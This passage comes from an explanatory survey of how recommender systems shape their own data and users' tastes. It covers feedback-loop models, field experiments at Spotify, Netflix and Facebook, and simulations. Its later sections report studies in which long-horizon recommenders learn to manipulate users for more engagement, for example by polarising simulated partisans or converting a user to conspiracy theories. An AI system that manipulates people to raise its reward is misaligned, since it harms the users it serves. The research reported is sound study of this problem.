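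Stable tastes and anchored ratings are compatible, because a correlation mainly reflects which films people rate higher than others, while a displayed number can push any one rating up or down. A 2003 paper by Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec, cited in the 2013 study, is subtitled "Stable demand curves without stable preferences". Someone may reliably prefer heist films to musicals but have no fixed view on whether a particular heist film deserves three stars or three and a half. A displayed prediction can most easily influence that choice of star rating, and a recommender trained on star ratings will treat the influenced rating as the person's own preference.

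## Feedback loops in simulations, at Spotify and at Netflix

A recommender shapes its own data by choosing what people see, whether or not it displays its predictions. The resulting feedback loop can give someone a lopsided feed even if their tastes never change.

### A loop around a person who never changes

Suppose a woman likes cycling videos and chess videos equally and clicks on every one she sees. By chance, her first ten videos were six about cycling and four about chess. The system fills the next ten places in proportion to the square of each topic's clicks:

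cycling's share = 6² / (6² + 4²) = 36/52 = 69%

She clicks on all of those too, which brings the average totals to 12.9 and 7.1. Cycling then gets 77% of the next ten places.

| Batch of ten | Cycling clicks so far | Chess clicks so far | Cycling's share of the batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 69% |
| 2 | 12.9 | 7.1 | 77% |
| 3 | 20.6 | 9.4 | 83% |
| 4 | 28.9 | 11.1 | 87% |
| 5 | 37.6 | 12.4 | 90% |

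After 50 videos, she has clicked on three cycling videos for every chess video. Someone who had always preferred cycling, or had recently come to prefer it, might have the same record. Her click rate is 100% throughout, so a company that tracked only engagement would find nothing wrong.

The squaring makes the imbalance grow. If the system filled places in direct proportion to clicks, cycling's share would stay at 60% on average, and if it raised clicks to any power below 1, the share would drift back towards half. Real systems don't square clicks, but many show only the highest-scoring items, which favours the leader even more strongly. A system that gave every place to the leading topic would stop showing her chess after the first ten videos.

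Dividing clicks by showings would solve this problem, because she clicked on six cycling videos out of six and four chess videos out of four. It wouldn't help with gardening videos, which she might also like but has never seen.

YouTube Music's home page has a real feedback loop, since its ranking model retrains continuously on the last four weeks of logs of what people were shown and how they responded. *Breaking the Loop* (Ranganathan, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's attempts to get more new releases and unfamiliar music onto the page. Google tested six changes for two weeks, each on millions of daily visitors. The feedback loop cancelled out changes that affected only the last step, such as raising the scores of recent releases. A correction for position, like the one YouTube had used for its suggested videos, made popular items less dominant and the page more varied, but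 it didn't lead people to discover more music.

Ranganathan and colleagues point out that removing a bias from old data gives no evidence about a new song. The biggest gain for new releases came from estimating the uncertainty of the model's predictions for each item and favouring items with uncertain predictions, though this somewhat reduced engagement or variety.

### When tastes drift towards what people see

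The woman's tastes could also change. She might come to prefer cycling because she sees so much of it, and the system's estimate would then become true. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) worked out when such a process would run to extremes. They represented a person's interest in an item as a number that can rise or fall without limit, and called the loop *degenerate* if interests move arbitrarily far from where they started.

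In the simplest version, each showing changes the interest like this:

new interest = (1 + k) × old interest + b

A positive k describes someone who wants more of a thing the more they see of it, and their interest moves further and further from where it started. With k = 0.1 and b = 0, an interest of 2 grows to about 5.2 after ten showings. A slightly negative k could describe someone who gets bored, and their interest settles towards a fixed value. With k = −0.1 and b = 0.1, an interest of 2 falls to about 1.35 after ten showings and continues towards 1.

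The paper also covers interests that change partly at random. It uses the term "strong degeneracy" for an interest that drifts outward without limit and does not return. This happens if no single showing can change the interest by more than a fixed amount and if, beyond some level, each showing moves it further out by at least some minimum on average.

Interests are weakly degenerate if they pass every limit at some point, even if they later come back. This requires little more than some chance that a high interest will rise further and a low one will fall further. A person whose interest fluctuates around a stable level would qualify, because even an extremely unlikely run of rises will happen given unlimited time. Jiang and colleagues write that interests degenerate "under very mild conditions", but the mildest conditions guarantee only weak degeneracy, which is no cause for concern.

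In their simulations, a person's interest in an item can keep growing. For the items that come to dominate, each click raises the person's interest by a small step, and each showing without a click lowers it by the same amount. At an interest of 0, the person clicks half the time, so the steps cancel out on average. At 1, the person clicks 73% of the time and the interest rises by an average of 0.46 steps per showing. At 3, it rises by an average of 0.91 steps.

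Five recommenders each chose five items at a time from a pool of 100. Four of them soon kept choosing the same five items, which also became the person's strongest interests. The fifth chose at random, and it also made the person's interests more extreme, but much more slowly. In this model, the person's own reactions cause their interests to become extreme, and the recommender affects how fast this happens.

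Continued exploration and a growing catalogue slowed or stopped the process. If the number of new items grows at least in proportion to time, a system can limit how often it shows each one. Platforms add videos constantly, but an "item" in the model can also be a whole category, and new categories appear much less often than new videos.

### Facebook's model of preference amplification

Jiang and colleagues treat items as unrelated, so a click on one chess video gives no information about whether the person will like another. *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues, 2021) uses a more realistic recommender, which matches users and items using the lists of numbers described in the first section. *Preference amplification* means that a person's interests narrow towards what the system recommends.

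The model assumes that people's tastes are always a little more extreme than the system predicts. If the system expects someone to like a video, the true probability that they will is higher than predicted, and if it expects dislike, the true probability is lower. With the paper's formula and a middling value for the user's sensitivity, someone with a predicted 62% chance of liking a video has a true chance of 79%. Once the system corrects its prediction to 79%, the true chance rises to 85%. The gap between the predicted and true chances shrinks as opinions become firm but never disappears.

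Kalimeris and colleagues prove that the system and the person can settle into a steady state only if every score is zero, and that any departure from that state grows. The proof requires items that vary along every dimension the model uses, a condition that is easy to meet. But most of the conclusion follows directly from the assumption that a person's tastes always run ahead of the system's predictions, since the system can then never catch up. The proof therefore doesn't show whether real people drift like this.

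The model is more useful for understanding the recommender's part. The probability of showing an item with score s is proportional to e^(βs), so β plays the same role as the power of two in the cycling example. If two items have scores of 1 and 0, the first gets 62% of showings when β is 0.5 and 88% when β is 2. In the simulations, a higher β concentrated recommendations faster on the items that the recommender initially expected the person to like. The recommender could also find rare material. If a simulated user initially leaned towards a type of item that made up 0.1% of the catalogue, the probability of showing that type kept rising.

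Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, reach a similar conclusion about a system that treats people's tastes as fixed, although they drift towards what it recommends. Under some conditions the system still learns what people want, but it can polarise their preferences if it explores too little. None of these recommenders is meant to change people, unlike those in the next section.

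Kalimeris and colleagues also ran a live test on Facebook's video recommendations. They looked for users whose recommended videos had averaged more than 25% borderline nudity over a week, according to a classifier. (The videos didn't break Facebook's rules.) Facebook multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1 for 37,000 of these users and left the ranking unchanged for another 37,000. Over three weeks, the first group saw fewer and fewer of the videos, and their likes, comments and other interactions increased by up to 2%. Facebook's own summary, *When do recommender systems amplify user preferences?* (Bhagat, Kalyanaraman and colleagues, 2021), gives the increase as 2% rather than "up to 2%".

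So ranking by predicted engagement had been reducing engagement for these users, much as YouTube's promotion of tabloid-style videos had reduced its watch time. The result is consistent with preference amplification, but equally consistent with a feedback loop that left preferences unchanged, in which people clicked on a few such videos and were then shown far more than they wanted. The researchers did not ask users what they wanted before and after, so the test can't show which happened.

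### Range, similarity and hits

People who say that recommenders narrow culture may mean that each person consumes a smaller range of things, that people consume more similar things, or that hits take a larger share of consumption. An example with four imaginary people who listen to podcasts A to E shows that these can change independently. Overlap is the number of podcasts both people in a pair hear, divided by the number that at least one of them hears.

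| What the four people hear | Podcasts per person | Average overlap between two people | Share of plays for the top podcast |
|---|---|---|---|
| A; B; C; D | 1 | 0% | 25% |
| AB; AB; AB; AB | 2 | 100% | 50% |
| AB; BC; CD; DA | 2 | 22% | 25% |
| AB; AC; AD; AE | 2 | 33% | 50% |

From the top row to the one below, each person's range doubles, but the group as a whole goes from listening to four podcasts to two. Diversity would appear to rise if you measured only individual range, and to fall if you measured only hits.

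Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated 100 users with fixed tastes to study how similar people's choices become. At each step, every user consumes one new item, chosen partly for its appeal and partly for its place in the recommended list, so recommendations can't change how many items each person consumes. Some overlap between users is desirable, since people with similar tastes should often enjoy the same things. The researchers therefore compared the overlap with what perfect recommendations would produce.

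When a recommender trained only once, overlap rose slightly above the ideal level and then returned to it. When it retrained at every step on behaviour it had influenced, overlap kept growing without making users any better off. This excess similarity is called *homogenisation*, and users who benefited less from the recommendations generally had more of it.

Chaney and colleagues found that two algorithms could homogenise users to a similar degree and still differ in how much consumption went to the most popular items. They measured this concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all items are equally popular and approaches 1 if a single item gets all the consumption. In a preliminary trial, reweighting the data to account for the system's influence reduced homogenisation and made users better off, which is encouraging for corrections like dividing clicks by showings.

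*Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* (2026) defines *popularity bias* as the tendency of recommenders to show well-known items disproportionately often. Popular items generate more data, so the system learns more about who likes them.

The bias can also drive away people with unusual tastes. Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stay or Stray*, model a mainstream group and a niche group whose preferences never change. The recommender guesses which group each visitor belongs to. A correct guess makes the visitor's group more likely to return, and a wrong guess makes it less likely. Because the mainstream group supplies more data, the system serves it better. If the two groups look similar enough in the data and the mainstream share is above a threshold, the niche group eventually disappears.

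The researchers, some of whom work at Amazon Music, compared the model with about 410 million interactions from a commercial music service. Listeners with niche tastes left at a disproportionately high rate, as the model predicts. Such departures can look like a change in preferences. If 80 of 100 users prefer hits and half of the other 20 leave, the share who prefer hits rises from 80% to 89%, although nobody's preferences have changed.

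Simulations based on real consumption records have produced different results on how feedback loops affect the variety of what each person consumes. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) used Amazon purchases and found that the loop increased each shopper's variety while concentrating total demand on a few popular products. The same group's *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) found that this increase depended on what was compared. At the end of a simulation, shoppers who often followed recommendations could have more varied purchases than shoppers who rarely did. But within each simulation, individual variety fell over time with every recommender used. The same happened with listening records from Last.fm.

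The recommender may not have caused that fall. How often people followed recommendations mainly affected how varied their choices were, not how that variety changed over time. When the simulated people choose for themselves, 40% of the options they consider come from their own past consumption and 40% from whatever is currently popular. These habits could narrow their choices even without recommendations.

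### Spotify's podcast shelf

In April 2019, Spotify began a two-week experiment on 852,937 paying subscribers in 17 countries who had never streamed or followed a podcast there. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) reports the results. Everyone saw a shelf called "Podcasts to Try" near the top of the app's home screen. For about half of them, a neural network chose ten podcasts based mainly on the music they had listened to. The others saw the ten podcasts most popular among users of their gender, age group and country.

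Personalisation raised podcast streams by 28.90%, from about 0.08 to 0.10 per person, so at least nine in ten people in each group streamed none. The study measured all three kinds of narrowing among those who streamed any.

To measure individual range, the researchers looked at how evenly each person's streams were spread over 13 categories, such as comedy and true crime, using Shannon entropy:

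range = −Σ (share of category × natural logarithm of that share)

Someone who streams only comedy scores 0, and someone who splits their streams evenly between comedy and sport scores 0.69. The average was 11.51% lower with personalised recommendations. Personalisation also attracted 36% more listeners, and the newcomers may have had narrower tastes, so the comparison is not strictly causal. But the researchers estimated that range also narrowed among people who would have listened either way.

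The result depends heavily on which people are included. When the average covers everyone in the experiment, with a 0 for people who streamed nothing, personalisation raised average range by 21%. The category tags are also crude, since one podcast with four tags counts as more varied than two different comedy shows.

Differences between people's listening grew by 5.96%. Listening also became less concentrated on hits, with the Gini coefficient for the 1,000 most-streamed podcasts falling from 0.692 to 0.642. Both changes are the opposite of homogenisation, but the choice of comparison group partly explains them. Spotify gave that group lists of popular podcasts that were identical for everyone of the same gender, age group and country. Almost any personalised list would spread listening more widely.

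The experiment also contained no feedback loop. Spotify prepared the recommendations in advance and didn't update them, and the shelf disappeared once someone had streamed or followed a podcast. Holtz and colleagues therefore measured a single round of personalisation.

People with personalised shelves also streamed 10.47% more podcasts from other parts of the app, and those streams were 3.31% less diverse, which may be a sign that their preferences had changed. However, the effects shrank quickly after the experiment, and some disappeared, which is evidence against a lasting change. That evidence is weaker for the later weeks, because Spotify gave everybody the personalised shelf in late May.

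Other research is mixed. Holtz and colleagues cite an earlier field experiment by Lee and Hosanagar, in which recommendations kept the variety of each person's purchases the same or raised it slightly, but made overall sales more concentrated. That experiment measured sales of products rather than categories of content, and it used a different recommender. They also cite an observational study of Spotify, which found that people's listening was less varied when algorithms chose the music, and that people with varied listening were less likely to leave the service. The study shows only a correlation, but if variety does help to keep subscribers, a system that narrows listening to gain streams this week could lose subscribers later.

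### Netflix's frozen algorithm

Netflix ran a much larger test on 8,559,252 subscribers for 60 days between February and April 2025. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, November 2026) describes the results. In this kind of test, which companies call a holdback, some subscribers kept the recommendation algorithm as it was at the start, while the others received every improvement Netflix released during the period.

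The researchers measured concentration by squaring each title's share of recommendations or plays and adding up the squares. A hundred equally popular titles would give 0.01, and ten would give 0.1. The improvements reduced this index by 5.7% for recommendations and 1.2% for plays. That is like going from 100 equally popular titles to 106 for recommendations and 101 for plays.

Most of the lost share came from the top 5% of titles and went to the next 45%. The least popular half hardly gained. Aridor and colleagues explain this by popularity bias. When the system has too little evidence about who would like a title, it recommends a hit instead. A better algorithm needs less evidence, which helps titles with a moderate audience. The most obscure titles still have too little data, and the hits already reach most of the people who want them.

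Viewing hours rose by 0.37%, and the number of different titles each account played rose by 1.2%. Netflix had already tested each change separately to check that it was an improvement, so the rise in viewing is unsurprising. The shift away from hits is more informative, because none of the changes selected titles by popularity.

Subscribers also found more titles that seemed to suit them. The number they watched for at least 30 minutes on the first day, or to the end if the title was shorter, rose by 1.3%, and the number they gave a thumbs-up rose by 0.57%. But the average title suited them about as well as before. The proportions they watched for 30 minutes and gave a thumbs-up both fell very slightly, while the proportions they watched for 15 and 45 minutes did not detectably change. People who start more titles eventually reach some that suit them less, which could hide an improvement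 in the earlier ones. The researchers tried to allow for this but couldn't tell whether titles suited subscribers better or worse than before.

All six authors worked at Netflix during the project. This gave them data that outsiders can't get, but Netflix benefits from a finding that better recommendations spread viewing beyond the hits. A more basic limitation is that the study compares a newer algorithm with a slightly older one, so it doesn't show how concentrated viewing would be without personalised recommendations.

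### Why the simulations and experiments differ

The studies disagree less than their headline results suggest, because they measured different things against different comparisons.

| Study | Comparison | One person's range | Similarity between people | Concentration on hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation with fixed tastes | Perfect recommendations | Fixed by design | Rose | Depended on the algorithm |
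| Spotify | Popular podcasts in the person's demographic group | Fell | Fell | Fell |
| Netflix | An algorithm up to 60 days older | Slightly more titles per account | Not measured | Fell |

A recommender could make people's choices more alike than perfect recommendations would, but less alike than a bestseller list would. The Spotify result therefore doesn't refute the simulation by Chaney and colleagues, though it counts against the broader claim that personalisation makes everyone consume the same things.

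Netflix's count of titles is a poor measure of range, because five crime dramas count for more than two very different films, and several people may share an account. Neither experiment measured political narrowing, which a later section covers.

The experiments also provide little evidence about the runaway loops that Jiang and colleagues and Kalimeris and colleagues describe. Spotify's experiment didn't use people's responses to update the recommendations, and 60 days at Netflix may be too short for tastes to drift far. A direct test would give two groups of users separate recommenders, each learning only from its own group, and follow both groups for a long time. This is hard for a company to do because, as Ranganathan and colleagues explain, a small test group doesn't produce enough data to train a large ranking model.

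## Simulated recommenders that learn to change their users

In the simulations covered so far, people's tastes drifted even though no recommender planned for it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes a stronger claim in *Human Compatible* (2019), arguing that a system maximising clicks does better to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable" than to just show people what they like. A blog post that quotes the passage, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (2021), calls this "a pretty bold and surprising claim".

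A recommender can get more clicks from predictable people because it chooses what they see. Suppose one person has a 50% chance of clicking on any video, while another clicks on 90% of cycling videos and 10% of everything else. Both click half the time when shown an even mix of cycling and other videos. But a recommender that has learned the second person's taste can raise their click rate to 90% by showing them only cycling videos, while no choice of videos will raise the first person's. Russell adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so a system could get more clicks by making its users' views more extreme.

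### Credit for later clicks

Russell's argument applies only if the training objective rewards an early recommendation for the later clicks it made possible. A system that picks each item only for that item's chance of a click gets no reward for what the person clicks on next week, so its training doesn't favour recommendations that make those later clicks more likely.

A *long-horizon recommender* has an objective of this kind, because its training maximises engagement summed over many future interactions. Engineers usually build one with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward. The objective is the expected value of

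r(u₀, a₀) + γ r(u₁, a₁) + γ² r(u₂, a₂) + …

where uₜ is the user's state at step t, including their preferences, aₜ is the item shown and r is the resulting engagement. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later engagement counts. A second formula describes how the user changes:

uₜ₊₁ = f(uₜ, aₜ)

If γ is 0, only the next response matters. If γ is above 0 and recommendations can alter preferences, the system can increase its total by changing the user's preferences. The objective counts an increase the same way whether it comes from learning what someone likes or from changing it.

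Suppose moderate items average 0.5 clicks per showing. Extreme items average only 0.3 for the first three showings, but by then the person has acquired a taste for them, and the average rises to 0.8.

| Items shown | Clicks if all are moderate | Clicks if all are extreme |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 6.5 |

A one-step system would never start showing the extreme items, because 0.3 is less than 0.5. It would show them to somebody who had already acquired the taste, so it can exploit a change in preferences but won't give up clicks to cause one. A system that counts ten steps will give up those clicks. With no fixed end and a discount factor γ, the shifting strategy wins if 0.3 + 0.5γ³ is greater than 0.5, so when γ is above about 0.74.

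The strategy also depends on people staying. If each of the first three extreme items had a 10% chance of driving the person away for good, the expected total over ten steps would fall from 6.5 to 4.9, and showing moderate items would give a higher total. A system that optimises for the long run therefore has an incentive to avoid annoying people as well as to change them.

### When a one-step learner finds the incentive

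An incentive can exist without a system ever responding to it. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) call an incentive *hidden* if the learning method would not find it even with unlimited training, and *revealed* if it would. They asked whether changing the training procedure could reveal an incentive while the reward stayed the same.

One of their tests is a game in which a program plays each round against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. The researchers set the program to maximise only the current round's reward, so it should defect. Cooperating would mean giving up reward now to improve its later circumstances, much like showing the extreme items in the example.

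Ordinary learning methods almost always defected, as intended. The researchers then added an outer loop, population-based training, which runs many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often cooperated, because the outer loop selected those that happened to have improved their own circumstances, even though no individual learner took future rewards into account.

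Setting γ to 0 was not a complete safeguard, even without the outer loop. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, mostly cooperated in three of five runs. The program tended to repeat its moves, so cooperation in its data often came just after an earlier cooperative move, when rewards were higher.

Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news service. Its simulated users belonged to several types, each with its own interests and loyalty to the service. Whenever the recommender put an article at the top for one type of user, that type became more interested in the article's topic. Their loyalty rose or fell depending on how much the article interested them. The recommender was trained only to predict the next click.

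With population-based training, the recommender's predictions became accurate sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and further. The mix of users changed faster too, and typically collapsed to a single type within a few hundred steps. Among recommenders with the same accuracy, population-based training caused extra change only when accuracy was above 60%, which suggests that weaker recommenders couldn't exploit the incentive to change users.

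The researchers tried to remove the incentive by moving each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that no learner would benefit from changes it had made. This worked in the game but not in the news service.

Companies also have an outer loop, because they choose which version of a recommender to launch by testing versions on random groups of users. Each user normally stays in one group throughout the test, so a version's results in week three partly reflect how it affected its users in weeks one and two. This only loosely resembles population-based training, which copies everything the winning learner has learnt, while a company mostly selects between designs. Even so, a ranker with a one-step formula may have long-run incentives.

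### A simulated system that polarises people first

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) tests a long-horizon recommender on simulated users that it could directly change. The recommender made 30 recommendations to each user, choosing each time between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing news source. The table gives the five users' initial chances of clicking.

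| User | Left-wing source | Centrist source | Right-wing source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Each time a left-wing user saw a right-wing article, their chance of clicking on left-wing articles rose, up to a maximum of 0.75. The reverse applied to right-wing users. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on research suggesting that exposure to opposing views can make people more partisan, though they say they simplified it greatly.

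The system used Q-learning, and its only inputs were which sources it had shown and which articles the user had clicked on. With left-wing users, it showed centrist and left-wing articles for roughly the first quarter of the session, which revealed their political leaning. In the second quarter it mostly showed right-wing articles, although few users clicked on them. For the rest of the session it showed left-wing articles, which the users now liked much more. It did the opposite with right-wing users.

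The arithmetic is the same as in the earlier example. The strong-left user would click on about 12 of 30 articles if shown only left-wing ones. Suppose eight right-wing articles are enough to push that user to the maximum. Those eight would get 0.8 clicks and the remaining 22 would get 16.5, for a total of about 17.

Nothing the system showed the centrist user could change their preferences, so it recommended what they already liked. This is good evidence that it had learnt to exploit the effect of its recommendations, and not just to show people articles they disliked. It also used the same three phases on left-wing and right-wing users who weren't in its training data.

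A crude alternative did about as well. It chose sources at random for the first ten recommendations and then stayed with whichever had the best click rate. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training repeatedly settled on the manipulative strategy even though a safer one earned similar rewards. The result also suggests that planned manipulation gained the system little here. The alternative could still polarise partisan users by accident, since about a third of its random choices would show them the opposing side.

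### Estimating the change before launch

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to estimate how an unreleased recommender would change people, and tested the method on simulated users.

They represented each user's preferences as a direction on a circle. All users started near 130°. Users near 270° chose more consistently than others, so a recommender could earn more engagement by moving people there, a simple case of Russell's predictability argument. The researchers also assumed, drawing on an economic theory of chosen preferences, that users drift towards tastes that the items on offer would satisfy more easily.

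The researchers trained a neural network on records of what these users had seen and chosen, with no information about how their preferences changed. The network had to infer each person's current preferences to predict their next choice. The researchers could then use it to simulate how the same people would respond to a new recommender. It correctly predicted how preferences would develop under a recommender that chose items at random, though it had not been trained on data from that recommender.

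Deciding which changes are acceptable is harder. Carroll and colleagues defined two sets of preferences they were willing to trust: the person's starting preferences, and what the paper calls the "natural" preferences the person would have developed with the random recommender. They then asked how much the person would have valued the chosen items according to each set, and penalised recommenders whose choices scored badly. The table gives average totals over 1,000 simulated runs.

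| Recommender | Engagement | Value by starting preferences | Value by "natural" preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| One-step with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The ordinary long-horizon system got the most engagement, but only by moving people to a part of the circle where they chose things their earlier selves would have slightly disliked. The one-step system moved them in the same direction, but less far. With the penalty, the long-horizon system kept people much closer to the trusted preferences. This is partly by design, because the researchers trained it on the same measures they used to judge it.

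Engagement drops from 7.49 to 5.28, a loss of about 30%, though the paper describes it as slight. Companies launch changes that raise engagement by a tenth of a percent, so few would voluntarily accept a loss this large.

A real company cannot see users' true preferences, so it would have to judge recommenders by the network's estimates. Carroll and colleagues also tested those estimates. Across the three columns combined, a long-horizon system trained without the penalty on simulated responses from the network had a true score of 3.36 but an estimated score of 7.17. The penalised version had a true score of 15.52 and an estimated score of 15.15. The network ranked the two correctly but gave the manipulative one more than twice its true score. A company that used a fixed pass mark instead of comparing systems could therefore approve one that it should have rejected.

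### How much depends on the invented users

In all three studies, the researchers decided in advance that recommendations would change people and that the system would be rewarded for some of those changes. Krueger and colleagues say the change occurs "by construction", and Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive.

Different assumptions about people lead to different results. In *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025) modelled people who know that content influences them and respond by consuming less of it. These users could prevent or limit unwanted opinion changes while still getting some benefit from the platform. Real people probably vary, and someone who worries about being drawn into politics may not worry about celebrity gossip.

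In Kasirzadeh and Evans's study, a textbook learning algorithm repeatedly found this roundabout strategy from clicks alone, which answers the objection that no ordinary algorithm would discover it. But the system had only three sources to choose from and could train on the same five users for as long as it needed. A real platform has billions of items, and a strategy that takes weeks to work is much harder to find in its data. Finding out whether feeds change people's attitudes at all requires field experiments, such as the later one on X.

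### How far ahead deployed systems look

Another objection is that most real rankers optimise only one step ahead, and many still do. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes ranking by predicted short-term engagement as common practice. In *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval*, Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026) say much the same about the models that find candidates for ranking. They add that some systems advertised as using reinforcement learning, such as OneRec, learn to agree with an existing ranking model instead of maximising long-term reward. Their long-horizon music recommender uses a γ of 0.9, high enough for the shifting strategy to win in the worked example, but they tested it only on recorded data.

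In 2019, YouTube described a recommender trained by reinforcement learning that was one of many programs nominating videos for a separate model to rank (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026). By 2024, YouTube was using a long-term objective for the ranking itself. *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that maximises a discounted sum of future rewards, based on viewers' satisfaction with what they watch. It even estimates the future value of a viewer who ignores the whole list, since that person may come back through another page. YouTube launched the system first on the watch page, then on the home page and Shorts. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) confirms that the watch page's ranker estimates long-term value, using rewards built from behaviour within a session. AI agents now propose changes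 to those rewards, and YouTube keeps the changes that improve its main business measures in live tests. This outer loop closely resembles the one Krueger and colleagues studied.

Other companies have reported live results. *RecoMind* (2025) reports that a system that plans for a whole session produced 8.85% more watches than a one-step ranker, in a test with 40 million users on a video service. Kuaishou, a Chinese video app, trained a recommender on the lifelong value of the relationship between a viewer and a creator. The recommender raised average watch time by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021%, according to *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025).

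Pinterest, a site where people save images, has stated an objective that matches Russell's premise almost exactly. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) defines the ideal objective as a discounted sum of rewards, each 1 if the user returns within a set time and 0 otherwise. The formula includes "user dynamics", the way a person's behaviour responds to past recommendations.

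Return visits are too rare, and too hard to trace to one Pin, to train on directly, so Pinterest uses proxies. Its engineers studied people who had been active on at most one day a week and looked for behaviour that came before a lasting rise to three or more days. Saving Pins and exploring related ones in depth predicted the rise well, but skimming many topics did not. The ranking model now predicts how much of this deeper activity will follow each Pin, usually within the same session. The engineers acknowledge in their paper that the evidence for the proxies is a correlation, but in live tests the new rewards raised the number of weekly users by about 0.1%.

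Jiang, Ordorica and colleagues (2025), in *Save, Revisit, Retain*, describe an earlier Pinterest system with a longer time horizon. They trained the ranker to predict whether someone would save a Pin and open it again within seven days. In a two-month test on 24 million users, this raised the number of active users by 0.1%.

One of Pinterest's newer rewards favours new interests. If someone engages with a Pin unlike anything in their history, that example counts double in training. The company reasons that people stay longer if they find new uses for the service. In a live test, the share of weekly users with at least two such uses rose by 0.18%. This may mean only that people found Pins for interests they already had, such as an upcoming wedding. But a system that is rewarded more when people take up something new is closer to Russell's scenario than one that predicts the next click.

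None of these Pinterest models plans a sequence of recommendations, but they could still reach the strategy in the worked example in stages. Suppose someone happens to have seen two extreme items. Showing a third loses 0.2 clicks now but raises the person's response to all later ones to 0.8, so even a one-step ranker would then keep showing them. A model trained on many such cases to predict later engagement will score the third showing highly. After retraining, it will also score the second highly, because a third now tends to follow, and eventually it will do the same for the first. This requires logs with enough chance runs of extreme items and a model that can tell how many each person has seen. YouTube's 2024 ranker occasionally moved a random video to the top, which would produce some of those runs, but with only about 10,000 adjustable parameters it may have been too simple to make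 that distinction.

So the claim that deployed systems look only one step ahead is out of date. However, nobody has shown that a live system changes people's preferences because its training rewards it for doing so. The companies' tests measured watching, saving and returning, all of which could rise because recommendations fit people better. If a system were planning to shift someone's preferences, the logs should contain recommendations that the system predicted the person would ignore, followed by rising interest in similar items. But the same pattern would appear if the system were exploring or helping someone discover a new hobby. Distinguishing these explanations would require a separate measure of people's preferences, as any test for a preference shift does, and a comparison group whose recommender was not rewarded for later engagement.

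### Which changes are wrong

Even clear evidence of a shift in preferences wouldn't settle whether the shift was wrong. Suppose the moderate items in the worked example are pop songs and the extreme ones are jazz, which this listener needs three tries to enjoy. The numbers and the system's strategy are the same, but the shift now seems to benefit her.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that mathematics alone may not identify the right standard for judging systems that change their users' preferences. In their main example, a system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob would hate this now, so the first step scores −100. Once converted, he values each further conspiracy video at +100. If the system scores each response by Bob's preferences at that moment, converting him gives a positive total in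 any session of more than two steps. Recommenders that optimise over long horizons score responses this way, because each click reflects the user's preferences at the time.

Judging everything by Bob's starting preferences would protect him, but it would also preserve whatever he already believed. If he started out believing conspiracy theories, the system would keep showing them to him forever. Kasirzadeh and Evans describe a similar problem, in which someone becomes interested in politics independently but the recommender keeps treating them as uninterested.

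Asking people afterwards is no more reliable, because the converted Bob approves of his conversion. The 2024 paper adapts another case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he does nothing about it, and he would dislike the life if he became one. An assistant that motivates him to pursue it serves his current preferences at the expense of his future ones. The paper compares eight standards for such cases and finds faults in all of them. Some reward influence that people would object to, and others are so cautious that the best action under them is often to do nothing.

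Limiting how much a system may change someone's preferences avoids having to choose between the person's earlier and later selves. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes "bounded influence", with one cap on the change in a single step and another on the total. It measures both against how the person's preferences would have developed under a baseline system. Caps like these would at least slow a harmful shift, but they restrict a new interest in jazz as much as one in conspiracy theories. Choosing the baseline is also a value judgement. The 2022 study uses a random recommender to represent "natural" development, but on a platform full of clickbait, that recommender would show people mostly clickbait.

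Another approach is to look at why the system made a recommendation. Kasirzadeh and Evans say that a system exploits "user tampering" if it would have recommended something else if recommendations couldn't change preferences. Krueger and colleagues similarly want to remove the incentive to change people without creating an incentive to keep them the same, so that a good argument can still change someone's mind.

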